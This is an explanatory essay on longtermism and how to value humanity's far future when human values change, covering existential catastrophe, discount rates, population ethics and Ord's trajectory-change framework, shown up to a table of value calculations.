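# How to weigh humanity's long-run future when human values change

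## What has to be judged, and the ideas needed to judge it

Philosophers who write about humanity's long-run future try to judge how much the far future matters compared with everything else a government, a charity or a person could attend to. They also try to decide what to do now, given that people living centuries or millennia from now may not share the values of people alive today.

The question of how much the future matters can't quite be separated from the question of whose values to judge it by. To judge how much the future matters, someone has to add up the good and bad things in it, or at least compare them. That requires a standard for what counts as good, which comes from somebody living now. Suppose the citizens of the year 3000 have no interest in personal freedom and live contentedly under a common plan. An evaluator who prizes freedom will give their world a low score, though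 they would give it a high one. So the evaluator and the citizens would also disagree about how much effort it was worth making in our century to ensure that their world came about.

### Value and held values

The word "values" has two meanings in ordinary English, and mixing them up makes the subject confusing. *Held values* are what people at a given time care about and believe to be right or good. *Value*, in the singular, is how good something is.

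Around 1800 many British parents and employers saw nothing wrong with an eight-year-old working a twelve-hour day in a cotton mill. This describes their held values. How bad the work was for the child is a question about value, and the later change in public opinion did not affect the answer, because the work was as exhausting before the reformers won the argument as it was after.

A *standard of value* is what an evaluator uses to judge whether a future is good or bad. It may match the evaluator's own held values, those of the future people concerned, or something neither has yet worked out. Philosophers who think value depends on what people care about also need to distinguish the standard from held values, because they have to settle whose caring counts, and at what date.

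### Expected value

Nobody knows how the future will go, so comparing actions by their effects on it means comparing gambles. The usual method is to calculate each action's *expected value* by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. If a future in which humanity survives the century is worth 100 units, extinction is worth 0, and the chance of survival is 80%, the expected value is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80. The units have no meaning except for comparing options.

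Both columns of that sum involve a choice. The value column needs a standard of value, and the probability column needs a decision about which probabilities to use. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, a philosopher's survey of definitions, Greaves (2023) sets out several candidates: the evaluator's own degrees of belief, the degrees of belief that the available evidence supports, or objective chances. The choice affects what counts as a risk. Before the first atomic explosion, some people worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, still counts the test as a real risk to the species because people can act only on the best estimate they have at the time.

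### Longtermism, weak and strong

*Longtermism* is the view that making the long-term future go better is a key moral priority for people alive now. Strong longtermism is the much stronger view that it is *the* key priority. Someone can accept the first view and still put most of her effort into reducing poverty today.

*Longtermism*, an essay from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, bases the case for longtermism on three premises: that we should care how the lives of future individuals go, that there could be vast numbers of them, and that people now can affect how the long run turns out. The first is a moral claim and the other two are mostly factual, so someone who thinks future people count as much as present people can still reject longtermism if they believe nobody can predictably help them. *Longtermism* also denies that the long run is the only thing that matters morally, or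 that it cancels what we owe the present generation, though critics often attribute both claims to the view.

*The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, by Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, summarizes the strong form as the view that what matters most about our actions, in many situations, is how they affect the long-run future. A more careful version says that in a wide class of decisions, the best option is among the few whose expected effects on the very long run are best. An early definition instead made long-run effects the main determinant of an action's value, but that could be true even when the long run gives no reason to choose one action over another. If every available action had the same enormous long-run value, and they differed only in their effects this decade, the sensible choice would be whichever did most good this decade. The careful version is *axiological*, meaning that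 it is about which option is best. A *deontic* claim, about which option one ought to choose, is a further claim, and someone who thinks duty sometimes permits less than the best can accept the axiological claim without it.

Two ways to improve the long-run future come up often. One is survival, which means making a long future more likely. The other is *trajectory change*, a lasting change in how good the future is at each time, not in whether there is one.

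### Extinction, existential catastrophe and potential

Greaves defines the extinction that matters here as the premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life that originated on Earth, rather than the more obvious "end of the human species". She includes "premature" because humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down. She doesn't limit the definition to humans because, if *Homo sapiens* gave way to a successor species that could think and feel at least as well, the loss of the old species would not necessarily be a disaster from an impartial point of view.

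Even this repaired notion misses cases that look about as bad, because humanity does not end early in them. A nuclear war might leave a small population at subsistence level, with advanced civilisation never returning. A totalitarian regime might take permanent control of the world. Extreme climate change might permanently cut the number of people the planet can support.

*Existential catastrophe* is the wider term. Bostrom gave the first influential definition in 2002, calling a risk existential if its bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He sorted the outcomes into four kinds. In a *bang*, intelligent life dies out in a fairly sudden disaster. In a *crunch*, human life goes on but never develops into posthumanity, his term for a society of people with greatly enhanced capacities. A *shriek* is a posthuman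 future that realises only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable. In a *whimper*, an advanced civilisation arises but drifts, gradually and irrevocably, until almost nothing we value remains.

The whimper shows how closely the two tasks are linked. Nobody has to die in it, and its inhabitants may be well satisfied with how things have gone. It is a catastrophe because "the things we value" are gone, and "we" means people today. An evaluator who judged by the later civilisation's own held values might find no catastrophe.

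Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, defines an existential catastrophe more briefly as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the clearest case, but civilisation might also collapse beyond recovery or survive in a terrible form it cannot escape. Ord describes what all three have in common as "getting locked into a bad set of futures". Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes his explanation that "humanity" does not exclude other animals, the environment or whatever species may succeed ours.

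So a great deal hangs on "potential", and Ord deliberately left open exactly how the range of possible futures fixes it. Greaves tries three readings:

- *The value of the best future still possible.* On this reading a catastrophe removes the best futures from the menu. She objects that hardly anything becomes strictly impossible, and offers the case of a global dictatorship that is almost sure to last until humanity dies out but has about a 1% chance of falling.
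- *Expected value.* Here potential falls whenever probability shifts heavily from much better futures to much worse ones.
- *Expected value on the assumption that humanity does the best it can.* This has some appeal as a picture of what we are capable of, but it assumes away the cases that frighten people. A permanent dictatorship is a catastrophe precisely because humanity is not expected to behave well under it.

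Some invented numbers show how the first two readings differ. Suppose the future is worth 100 before the dictatorship, 2 if the regime lasts and 100 if it falls. The best possible future is worth 100 before and after the takeover, so on the first reading humanity has lost nothing. Expected value drops from 100 to 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 100, or about 3. Expected value seems to give the right verdict, and Greaves concludes that "potential", properly understood, amounts to expected value.

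Her preferred test, put roughly, is that an event is an existential catastrophe if

expected value without the event − expected value given the event > α × (expected value without the event − expected value given immediate, painless extinction)

where α is some large fraction. She suggests 90% but would accept 50%. Extinction serves as the measuring rod, and that works only if extinction would itself be enormously bad, which some theories of population ethics deny.

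Anyone who forecasts changes in values has to read "given the event" as referring to what the event *causes*, not what it reveals. Greaves imagines a world dictatorship whose subjects don't know that it is permanent. When they find out, their estimate of the future's value collapses, but the catastrophe happened years earlier, when the regime took over. Similarly, a reliable forecast that our descendants will abandon something precious would be terrible news, but the forecast would not cause the loss.

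The definitions also cover more than the word "catastrophe" suggests. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, a forum essay, quotes a passage in which Ord accepts that merely freezing civilisation in its present state would qualify, if our potential greatly exceeds it. Such a catastrophe would not require any deaths or destruction. Whether the idea of potential can support such a broad definition is disputed. In *If Now Isn't the Most Influential Time Ever, When Is?*, her review of Ord's book, Kritika Maheshwari notes that the set of all futures still open to us includes horrifying ones, whose loss nobody should mourn.

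### A short history

The central moral idea is older than the terms now used to discuss it. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, argued in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that, from an impartial point of view, when a person lives makes no difference to the value of their happiness, though he granted that effects on posterity are less certain. In 1928 the Cambridge mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey, who like Sidgwick was not writing about the end of the world, built a theory of how much a nation should save. He refused to give later enjoyments less weight merely because they come later, a practice he thought ethically indefensible.

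Nuclear weapons changed how people thought about future generations. In *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), Jonathan Schell asked readers to consider not only the deaths in a nuclear war but also the loss of all the generations that would never be born. Two years later, Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* gave the question its philosophical form, partly by comparing peace with two nuclear wars, one that kills everyone and one that leaves some survivors. Parfit also describes a man who leaves broken glass in a wood, where it cuts a child a hundred years later, and asks whether it matters morally that the child did not exist when the man left the glass. 80,000 Hours still uses this example to introduce the topic.

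Bostrom then broadened a concern with nuclear war into a general category, existential risk. In 2002 he complained that there was little systematic work on such risks. He argued that people normally learn to manage a danger by trial and error, which is useless against a disaster that allows no second attempt. The Oxford philosopher William MacAskill coined the name "longtermism" in 2017, and at first used it for something close to the strong form. He later moved to the weaker definition, partly because he expected far more people to accept it.

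Two books for general readers followed. Ord's book (2020) concentrates on the danger that humanity's power has outgrown its wisdom. MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) gives more space to changes in moral values and the chance that one set of them becomes permanent. Academic work has since broadened to include critics as well as supporters, as in *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025), an open-access volume with contributors from philosophy, economics, psychology, law and several other fields.

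### Three programmes

An adviser to a large foundation has money for one of three programmes. All the numbers attached to them are illustrations and nobody's estimates.

**Programme A** cuts the risk of human extinction this century from 20% to 18%.

**Programme B** builds institutions in which later generations can examine their values and revise them: assemblies, archives, protected universities and so on.

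**Programme C** takes one value that people hold today and writes it into a charter that is nearly impossible to amend.

A looks the easiest to assess. It raises the chance of survival from 80% to 82%, so its worth is 0.02 × V, where V is the value of the future if humanity survives. With V at 100, A is worth 2 units. But the adviser has to get V from somewhere. Say she thinks it a coin-toss whether future people will care about the things she considers good, and by her own standard their world scores 100 if they do and 10 if they don't. Then V is 55 and A is worth 1.1. If she decides instead to judge each future by the standard of the people living in it, and they would be equally pleased with either, V goes back to 100 and A is worth 2 again. The programme still prevents the same amount of extinction risk. Only the yardstick has moved. (Were V to come out negative, A would do harm.)

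B and C both aim at trajectory change, but they conflict. B works if later generations, given the means to think, tend to improve on us, and it backfires if they reason their way to something dreadful. C protects against that, but it requires trusting the present generation's values. If the value in the charter is a good one, C may secure it for a very long time. If it is mistaken, or good but incomplete, the charter could bring about value lock-in, in which one set of values governs for ages and resists correction. On Ord's definition, that might itself be an existential catastrophe.

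To choose, the adviser has to settle what counts, how much of it is at stake, and whether humanity is still immature enough that its judgement can be expected to improve. Then she needs a view of how the values people hold are likely to change, and of whose values to judge the results by. Only then can she decide which choices to make binding, which to leave open, and how to divide effort between helping humanity survive and improving what survives.

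## Deciding how much future people and their achievements count

Most of the benefits of each of the adviser's three programmes come in the centuries after everyone now alive has died. Before she can estimate V, the value of the future if humanity survives, she has to decide whether people count for less because they live later, whether it is good that they exist at all, and whether anything about the future matters besides how well off its inhabitants are.

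### Discounting

Economists who weigh a cost today against a benefit later usually shrink the benefit by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. The standard formula for that percentage descends from Ramsey's work on saving, and economists call it the *Ramsey rule*:

discount rate = δ + η × g

Here δ is pure time preference, the discount a planner applies to a benefit only because it comes later, and g is the growth rate of consumption per head. The elasticity of marginal utility, η, measures how quickly extra money loses its usefulness as people get richer. If η is 1, an extra pound does half as much good for someone twice as rich, and if η is 2, it does a quarter as much.

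With δ at 1%, η at 1 and growth at 2%, the discount rate is 3% a year. Two-thirds of that comes from expecting our descendants to be richer than we are, so that a pound will do less for them, rather than from impatience. This part would be negative if we expected them to be poorer. It discounts money, not well-being, so only δ affects how much a future person's life counts.

A small δ has little effect over a few decades but can have a large effect over centuries. A rate of 1% divides the weight of a life 500 years from now by 1.01^500, or about 145, while a rate of 0.1% divides it by only about 1.65. Over much longer periods, even a rate of 0.1% has an enormous effect. Riedener calculates in *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation* that if goods lose just 0.01% of their importance each year, our interests are more than 10^43 times as important as those of people in a million years. So any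 constant rate above zero, however small, will eventually eliminate the case for longtermism.

The British economist Nicholas Stern used a δ of 0.1% in his 2006 review of climate policy to allow for the chance that humanity would not be around to enjoy the benefits. The arithmetic looks the same as for pure time preference, but Stern was multiplying each benefit by the probability that somebody receives it, as in any expected-value calculation. Pure time preference reduces the weight of a future life even when the planner is certain that the person will exist.

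Most philosophers think δ should be zero. Riedener imagines that at midnight the whole universe freezes for a thousand years and then carries on, without anyone noticing. If you have bought your partner a present for tomorrow's birthday, the birthday is now a millennium away, yet you seem to have just as much reason to have bought the present. A discount rate of 1% a year would also imply that a landowner in 1526 was right to think that one of his neighbours mattered as much as 145 people alive in 2026, which few people today would accept.

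The best-known argument for a positive rate is that counting later people equally would demand too much sacrifice. Because investments grow, each generation would seem to have to save a huge share of its income for the next. Ramsey noticed that his own rule required far more saving than anyone would normally recommend. The American economist Kenneth Arrow concluded that people may give their own generation some extra weight. But we can limit how much a generation has a duty to give up without claiming that happiness in 2526 is worth less than happiness now. Raising η also reduces the required saving, because it lowers the value of passing money from poorer people to richer ones.

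Another argument is that governments should follow their citizens' preferences, and citizens are impatient. This is more persuasive for a pension scheme than for the far future. A woman who would rather have a holiday this year than next is trading off parts of her own life. Her impatience doesn't show how she should treat future people, who can't vote on today's policies.

A third argument discounts future people according to their relationship to us rather than their distance in time. We may care more about our children than about strangers, and Andreas Mogensen, a philosopher at Oxford, has suggested that a whole generation might be related to later ones as a person is to ever more distant descendants. Riedener thinks this cannot discount future people enough to trouble longtermists. Even your most remote descendants are no less related to you than a complete stranger alive today, and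 you ought to care a good deal about strangers. Future people therefore never count for less than strangers do, which is enough to support longtermism if a quadrillion lives are at stake.

Economists disagree more than the textbook formula suggests. In *Discounting Disentangled* (2018), Moritz Drupp, Mark Freeman, Ben Groom and Frikk Nesje surveyed about 200 experts on how governments should discount long-term projects. The most common answer for the rate of pure time preference was zero, the median was 0.5% and the mean was 1.1%. These differences compound, so over 500 years the median rate divides a life's weight by about 12 and the mean rate divides it by about 237. The experts agreed more on the overall discount rate. The median was 2%, and more than three-quarters found that figure acceptable, though most did not derive their rate from the simple Ramsey rule.

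The survey is good evidence of the advice a finance ministry would get from economists, but weaker evidence of how much a person in 2500 matters. That is an ethical question, and training in economics gives no special authority on it. Zero seems the better rate for discounting people's wellbeing merely because they live later, given the birthday case and the weakness of the alternatives. An adviser who adopts it still has to say which future people she is counting.

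### New lives

Parfit's comparison of peace with two nuclear wars illustrates the distinction between people who will exist whatever we do and people whose existence depends on us. The first war kills 99% of the world's population and the second kills everyone. Parfit expected most people to see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars, but he thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater.

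Suppose that 8 billion people are alive today and that a trillion more would live later if humanity survived, even after the first war. If each life that a war cuts short or prevents counts as one unit of loss, the first war is 7.92 billion units worse than peace. The second war also kills the remaining 80 million people and prevents the trillion future lives, so the move from the first war to the second is about 126 times as bad as the move from peace to the first.

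That is roughly what the total view implies. On this view, one outcome is better than another if it contains more total well-being, counting everyone who ever lives. On a *person-affecting view*, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody. Nobody is worse off for never having been conceived, so the trillion people who would never exist don't count. The only loss in the second step is then the 80 million people it kills, which makes it about a hundredth as bad as the first.

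A third position, *neutrality about added lives*, holds that adding a happy person to the world makes it neither better nor worse. The philosopher and economist Broome calls this the intuition of neutrality. It gives the same result as the person-affecting view for Parfit's wars. Programme A would still have value under this view, because cutting the risk of extinction by two percentage points would save an expected 160 million of the people now alive, if extinction meant killing all of them. The programme would have to be weighed against other ways of saving 160 million lives.

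Each of these positions has awkward implications. On the total view, a world of 2 trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, at 1 unit of wellbeing each, is better than a world of 10 billion people with wonderful lives at 100 units each, because the first contains 2 trillion units and the second only 1 trillion. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. For neutrality, the problem arises with just one child. Suppose a couple could have no child, a child whose life would go fairly well, or a child whose life would go very well. If adding either child leaves the world exactly as good as it was, then the two worlds with a child are equally good, but the one with the happier child is surely better. A defender can say that the worlds with and without the child are impossible to rank, rather than equally good. But then adding a happy child can cancel a real loss to somebody else, because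 the world with both changes may also be impossible to rank against the original. Broome eventually gave up the intuition that adding people is neutral.

The person-affecting view has its own difficulty, which matters more for long-range plans. Mogensen, in *Staking Our Future*, explains it with the case of Hiroko, who plans to have a child and learns that she has an infection. If she conceives now, her child will be born blind. If she waits a year, the infection will clear and her child will be able to see. (Mogensen assumes for the sake of argument that blindness makes a life go less well; a reader who disagrees can substitute another condition.) Most people think Hiroko should wait. But the child she would have next year would be a different person, from a different egg and sperm. The blind child, whose life is worth living, can't complain that waiting would have been better for him, because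 he would never have been born.

Philosophers call this the *non-identity problem*, and almost any large policy raises it. Programme B would set up assemblies and universities, which would lead people to take different jobs in different towns, meet different partners and have children at different times. After some generations, nobody alive would have existed without the programme. If the world of 2500 is wiser and happier as a result, no one in it is better off than they would otherwise have been. So on a strict person-affecting view, Programme B does no good for anyone living in 2500.

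Many philosophers who doubt the total view find that incredible, and they accept what Parfit called the Same-Number Quality Claim: if two possible populations are the same size, the one whose members are better off is better, whoever they are. This is enough to make trajectory change valuable without assuming that bigger populations are better, but it leaves open whether everyone's extinction would be any worse than the deaths it involved. There are also intermediate views. Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, thinks it plausible that coming into existence with a happy life is a benefit even though nobody would otherwise have gone without it, and that this gives us perhaps a weak reason to create happy people.

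The philosopher Kieran Setiya finds it natural to regard the loss of 99% of humanity as almost as bad as the loss of everyone, according to a review of MacAskill's book in City Journal. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber 2019) reports experiments on how people outside philosophy judge Parfit's case, with more than 2,500 participants from the British public, the American public and British students. In the main experiment, participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everybody. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said which step was worse, from no catastrophe to 80% or from 80% to 100%.

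Only 23% chose the second step, so most people did not find extinction uniquely bad. The researchers changed the story for other groups. When the victims were zebras, 44% chose the second step. When the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them, 47% did. The figure was 50% when the instructions drew attention to the long-term consequences, and 77% when participants read that humanity, if it survived, would have a future better than the present in every way.

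The 23% figure is not good evidence that the public holds the person-affecting view. If people thought that missing future lives did not matter, a better future should not have made extinction seem so much worse to them. Schubert and his colleagues think that people focus on the deaths and overlook the long-run consequences, and the sterilisation result fits that explanation. The jump to 77% also suggests that ordinary people care what kind of future would be lost. If they expected later generations to stop caring about kindness or truth, the figure might well fall again.

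### Reasons that do not depend on adding up welfare

Some philosophers want humanity to continue but do not think that adding happy lives makes the world better, so they need another reason for it to continue. Samuel Scheffler, a philosopher at New York University, looks for that reason in what we already care about.

In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Scheffler imagines that you will live out your natural lifespan, but an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after your death. In a second version, taken from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, nobody dies early but the human race has become infertile. He thinks many people in either situation would lose heart. Restoring a cathedral would seem pointless, and so would looking for a cure for cancer if it would take decades to find. Perhaps even reading novels would be less enjoyable. Our projects rely on the assumption that people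 will come after us. The John Templeton Foundation's *The Legacy Paradox* quotes his explanation that this surprises us because we have overestimated our own self-sufficiency.

Scheffler went further and claimed that the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival does. He argued that we know everyone now alive will die fairly soon and don't treat it as a catastrophe, whereas universal infertility would strike us as one. Hiller (2023), in *Valuing the "Afterlife"*, argues that this inference is a fallacy. In James's novel, the people now living will die and nobody will replace them, so the characters' despair is a reaction to both losses together. Hiller compares this to a traveller who sets out across a desert with a dozen apples, a dozen oranges and no water. She can lose the apples without serious trouble, but if she then loses the oranges too, she dies. That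 doesn't make oranges more important than apples, because she would also die if she lost the oranges first and then the apples.

Hiller seems right about this, but the criticism only removes the ranking. Our projects may still depend heavily on having successors. As Hiller says, how heavily is partly a question for psychologists, and the philosopher Susan Wolf has suggested that people who knew they were the last generation could still find their lives worth living. Greaves raised a further worry in a review of Scheffler's later book on the subject, which is that the fact that we care about future generations doesn't show that we have reason to.

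Scheffler's reasons for caring about humanity's future come from attachment, and he acknowledges that the attitude behind them is conservative, since we want the things we value to last. If our successors stop caring about what we care about, whether those reasons still apply depends on the project. The cancer researcher needs successors who fall ill and would rather be well, a condition that is easily met. A poet writing in a language with 3,000 speakers needs successors who still read it, and if they let it die, their existence doesn't help her project. Scheffler can reply that we also value human inventiveness, which has always produced new ways of living. That helps with gradual change, but someone who cares about humanity for its inventiveness has no such reason to want a civilisation that has stopped inventing anything.

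Johann Frick argues in *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017) that humanity has *final value*, meaning that it is worth preserving for its own sake and not because we are attached to it. People often say the same of a great work of art. Frick bases this value on the human capacities to reason, use complex language, respond to moral considerations, and make and appreciate art. Of Parfit's two wars, only the second ends humanity, so Frick's view explains why it is so much worse than the first without adding up anyone's happiness. The view gives no reason to make the population large, since ten million people would keep humanity in existence as surely as ten billion.

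Frick's reason holds up better than Scheffler's when values change, because successors who thought our music hideous and our politics childish would still reason and make things. Frick's reason would no longer apply if they lost those capacities, or perhaps if they kept them but never used them. Whether Bostrom's whimper would be a loss on Frick's view therefore depends on what had been lost.

Knutzen develops an idea from a 1978 remark by the philosopher Jonathan Bennett. Bennett did not think the happiness of possible people gives us any reason to create them, but he felt it would be a shame if the human story stopped soon, because it has been exciting and includes long-term projects that nobody has finished. He treated this as a personal preference, which Knutzen tries to turn into a reason that others should recognise.

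He first distinguishes *perpetuation-value*, the value of keeping something going, from *progress-value*, the value of getting nearer to a goal. He assumes that art can't be completed, so we can ask only whether it is worth continuing. Science has a goal, the systematic understanding of nature, and it would be a great thing to reach it or even to get closer. Extinction would be bad partly because it would cut off that progress. The goal has to be worthwhile in itself, since nobody has a reason to finish a pointless job just because somebody started it.

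Knutzen also denies that this value is a form of welfare. In one possible future, humanity lasts a very long time without much cultural progress. In another, it lasts for less time but achieves everything it is capable of, and people are equally well off on average. The first future contains more total welfare, but the second seems more meaningful, and Knutzen thinks we could reasonably prefer it. He considers the objection that a grand pattern of achievement might be worth no more than a chain of lights arranged to look beautiful from space when nobody is there to see it. He replies that people take part in science, understand what it is for and care whether it succeeds.

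Knutzen's account implies that if humanity had never taken up such projects, or one day completed all the valuable ones, its extinction would involve no loss of this kind. Many readers will dislike this implication, but Masny argues in *Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures* that Knutzen need not accept it. Masny starts from Susan Wolf's view that a person's life is meaningful when she actively engages in worthwhile projects that she cares about. A person whose life is empty has a reason to find something worthwhile to do. In the same way, a humanity that had done nothing of value would have a reason to begin, and so a reason to survive until it could. Masny adds that making art and upholding people's rights are never finished, so they continue to provide such reasons.

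The two versions have different implications if people lose interest in our projects. Suppose that by the year 3000 nobody wants to understand nature and all the laboratories have closed. The strength of Knutzen's reason for wanting humanity to survive would then depend on how likely we think it is that somebody will take up the unfinished business again. On Masny's version, the people of 3000 could have a meaningful future by devoting themselves to something worthwhile that we have never thought of. Whether we or they should judge what is worthwhile is a separate problem.

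### From "better" to "ought"

Even if the adviser decides that the far future contains most of the value she could affect, it doesn't follow that she must spend the money there. She can be permitted to do less than the best, and some ways of bringing about the best are forbidden. Greaves and MacAskill argue that such permissions and prohibitions become insignificant when enough good is at stake. Because the stakes in the far future are astronomical, they conclude that we should usually do what is best for it.

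Mogensen accepts that the far-future option is often best but rejects the principle about stakes. In a case he takes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, Jones is trapped in the transmitter room of a television station, receiving painful electric shocks. To free him, the staff would have to interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match. Most people think they should rescue Jones however many viewers there are. Mogensen argues that, with enough viewers, the outcome is nevertheless better if Jones is left to suffer. Sparing a much larger group a slightly milder pain is better than sparing Jones his. Sparing a still larger group something milder is better again, and repeating this step eventually leads to sparing a vast audience a mere interruption. If "better than" carries along the chain, then enough disappointed viewers outweigh Jones. If we still ought to help him, a great deal of value can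 be at stake without determining what we ought to do.

That case concerns trivial benefits, and a good life in the year 3000 isn't trivial. So Mogensen's main argument uses Hiroko's case instead. He agrees that it would be better if she waited, but doubts that she is obliged to. She would be free to have a blind child if the only alternative were no child, and free to have no child if the only alternative were a sighted one. It would be odd if she were forbidden to have the blind child when she could have a sighted one instead. Mogensen doesn't claim that this proves his view, because permissions don't always combine in this way, but he thinks it puts the burden of proof on those who say she must wait.

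To explain how so much value could create no obligation, Mogensen borrows the philosopher Joshua Gert's distinction between a reason's power to *justify* an act and its power to *require* one. You may break a lunch date to save a stranger's life at great risk to your own. You may also decline that risk and stay home playing video games. But you may not break the lunch date just to play video games. The chance to save a life can therefore justify breaking the date without requiring you to give up your video games. Mogensen suggests that the happiness of people we could bring into existence is a similar kind of reason, which can justify great efforts on behalf of the future without obliging anyone to make them.

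A longtermist can answer that Hiroko's choice involves one child, while the far future involves trillions of people. Mogensen replies that if she may conceive without waiting once, she may do so repeatedly, and the total difference in value can then be as large as we like. This is the least convincing step in his argument, because an act can be permissible once without being permissible every time. Someone may be free to turn down any one appeal for charity, for example, and still do wrong by turning down every one.

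Even if the step holds, it leaves much of a longtermist's programme intact. A global catastrophe would kill people who are already alive, and we have obligations to them. Mogensen also considers a version of his view on which the misery of people we might create can oblige us to act, so we could be required to prevent a terrible future but free to leave a good one as it is. And the adviser at the foundation isn't being asked to sacrifice her own life plans. If Programme B is better, she has a strong reason to choose it, whether or not anyone could blame her for refusing.

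Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, sets aside the non-identity problem and accepts that future people have claims on us just as anyone else does. She argues that these claims are usually very weak. In her example, a philanthropist can either pay to treat ten patients, who will certainly die without treatment and almost certainly live with it, or fund research on AI safety. Funding the research would halve a one-in-a-million risk of a catastrophe that would kill all 100 million people in a country. This would save 50 lives in expectation, five times as many as the treatment.

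Curran then compares what each person stands to gain. Each patient would gain almost a whole life, while each of the 100 million would have their chance of dying reduced by five in ten million. Many philosophers think that small claims may not be added together to outweigh a very large one, which is why a bystander must stop a train to save a man on the track however many passengers will be late. To decide when a claim is too small to count, Curran asks whether you could decently refuse to bear that loss yourself to save someone else from the larger one. If a child is choking across the road, you may not stay on your side because of a tiny chance that a car will hit you. By this test, tiny risks do not count against near-certain death, so Arthur should treat the patients.

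Thinking about outcomes instead of individual chances does not justify the research, because there is no outcome in which 50 people die for lack of it. The catastrophe will either kill 100 million people or, almost certainly, not happen at all. Arthur cannot tell the patients that he let them die because he expected to save a larger number of others, since he is almost certain that his research money will save nobody.

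Curran considers the reply that some risks to humanity are large. She answers that future people's claims are weak because we can reduce these risks only slightly, however large they are. But the adviser's Programme A cuts the risk of extinction by two percentage points. Most of us would not blame a passer-by for refusing to run a 1-in-50 risk of death to save a stranger, so a claim of that size may well count on Curran's own test. Her argument is strongest against interventions with very small chances of success, and far-future interventions often seem to be of this kind.

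The more basic reply, which Curran herself states, is that if refusing to add up small risks means we should ignore catastrophes, and presumably much ordinary disaster planning too, perhaps we should give up the refusal. Mogensen, though sceptical of the obligation, thinks nobody should accept a view on which we ought to save one identified patient rather than vaccinate a population when vaccination would save millions. Curran wants to stop the train but still be at least allowed to work on catastrophic risks, and she suspects that no consistent moral theory permits both.

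Another objection concerns the kind of duty we have to future people. Some philosophers, including Unruh (2026) in *Against a Duty to Make the Future Go Best*, oppose an obligation to secure the best future. In an earlier chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (edited by Greaves and colleagues), Unruh notes that causing harm is intuitively worse than failing to produce a benefit. If our duty to future people is mainly not to harm them, then a government must not bury nuclear waste where it will poison a valley in 800 years, but it need not make the valley's people as happy as possible.

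Longtermists can accept much of this. People alive today are creating engineered diseases, nuclear arsenals and climate change, so restraint alone would address many of the dangers longtermists worry about most. The distinction is less helpful for extinction. Someone who causes human extinction prevents later people from existing, and if that isn't a harm to them, a duty not to harm doesn't protect them. The distinction is also hard to apply to Programme C, because a charter that binds people in the year 2800 to our opinions may do harm or good, and those who write it will probably be sure that it does good.

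Riedener's objection concerns us as much as future people. He imagines Leah, a Zen teacher who leads retreats and praises clarity of mind, but who admits to herself that meditation bores her and that she doesn't really believe the philosophy. Something is wrong with her life even if her pupils benefit, because she acts for the sake of values she does not appreciate. Riedener calls this inauthentic. To appreciate a value properly, a person has to respond to it with feeling and desire, and for the reasons that make it valuable.

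He then assumes that a good life consists at least partly in having objectively good things, such as friendship, achievement and virtue, and not only in feeling pleasure or getting what you want. He also assumes that the lives of people in the very distant future will be radically unlike ours. They may sense magnetic fields and enjoy an art we could not perceive, or merge with one another instead of forming friendships. If so, we cannot appreciate what will make their lives good, and a person who organised her life around it would be in Leah's position. Riedener also thinks that such work would add less meaning to her life than helping people whose good she understands. Unlike the argument from kinship, these points give reasons to care less about far-future people than about living strangers.

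Riedener admits that both assumptions are controversial. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters knows what she is promoting, whatever people enjoy a million years from now. Even on Riedener's own account of welfare, some goods may stay recognisable. Cave painters could not have imagined a video call, but they would have understood wanting to see a distant brother. Pain, fear and captivity are also fairly easy to picture in a strange setting, so the objection is weaker against preventing a terrible future than against building a wonderful one.

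Riedener's argument is also weaker over shorter periods. He counts people in the next couple of centuries as more or less our contemporaries, and reserves the argument for people perhaps ten thousand or a hundred thousand years away. How soon it begins to apply depends on how fast values and ways of life change. It is also unclear whether a foundation has a life that could be authentic or alienated, though the people who work there do. Riedener thinks we should plausibly do much more for the far future than we do now, but should still often help living people even when a longtermist project would be expected to do more good.

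## Calculating how much value is at stake

So far the adviser has used an invented figure of 100 for the value of the future if humanity survives. To replace it with an estimate, she needs to judge how long the future might last, how good each part would be, and how likely humanity is to reach it. Most published calculations assume the total view and count lives equally no matter when they are lived, so she can start with those assumptions.

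### The area under a curve

Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* represents the future as a line on a graph. Time runs along the bottom, and the height of the line shows how much value humanity is producing at each moment. The area under the line, from now until humanity ends, is the total value of the future. An action that changes the line is worth the new area minus the old one.

For a utilitarian, the height of the line at any time would be total happiness minus total suffering at that time. Others might include knowledge, art or the state of the world's ecosystems. But value has to be something we can add up, and each piece of it has to belong to a date. This rules out the view that what matters is the average well-being of everyone who will ever live, because on that view what the year 2300 contributes depends on all the other years. The whole line also needs a single standard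 of value. If the adviser judged 2100 by her own values and 3000 by the values of the people living then, she could not add the two heights together without a further standard for comparing them.

Ord defines four simple ways of changing the line. Suppose humanity will last another million years and produces 1 unit of value a year now, 10 at the end, and 8 on average. The whole future is then worth 8 million units. The first two rows of this table assume that the end date stays fixed.

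| Change | What happens to the line | Value added | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancement | Everything happens slightly earlier | (final height − present height) × time gained | One year earlier: 9 units |
| Speed-up | All later progress runs faster by some factor | (final height − average height) × (1 − 1/factor) × duration | 1% faster: about 19,800 units |
| Gain | Every year improves by the same amount | amount × duration | 0.01 units a year: 10,000 units |
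| Enhancement | Every year improves by the same proportion | (factor − 1) × average height × duration | 1% better: 80,000 units |

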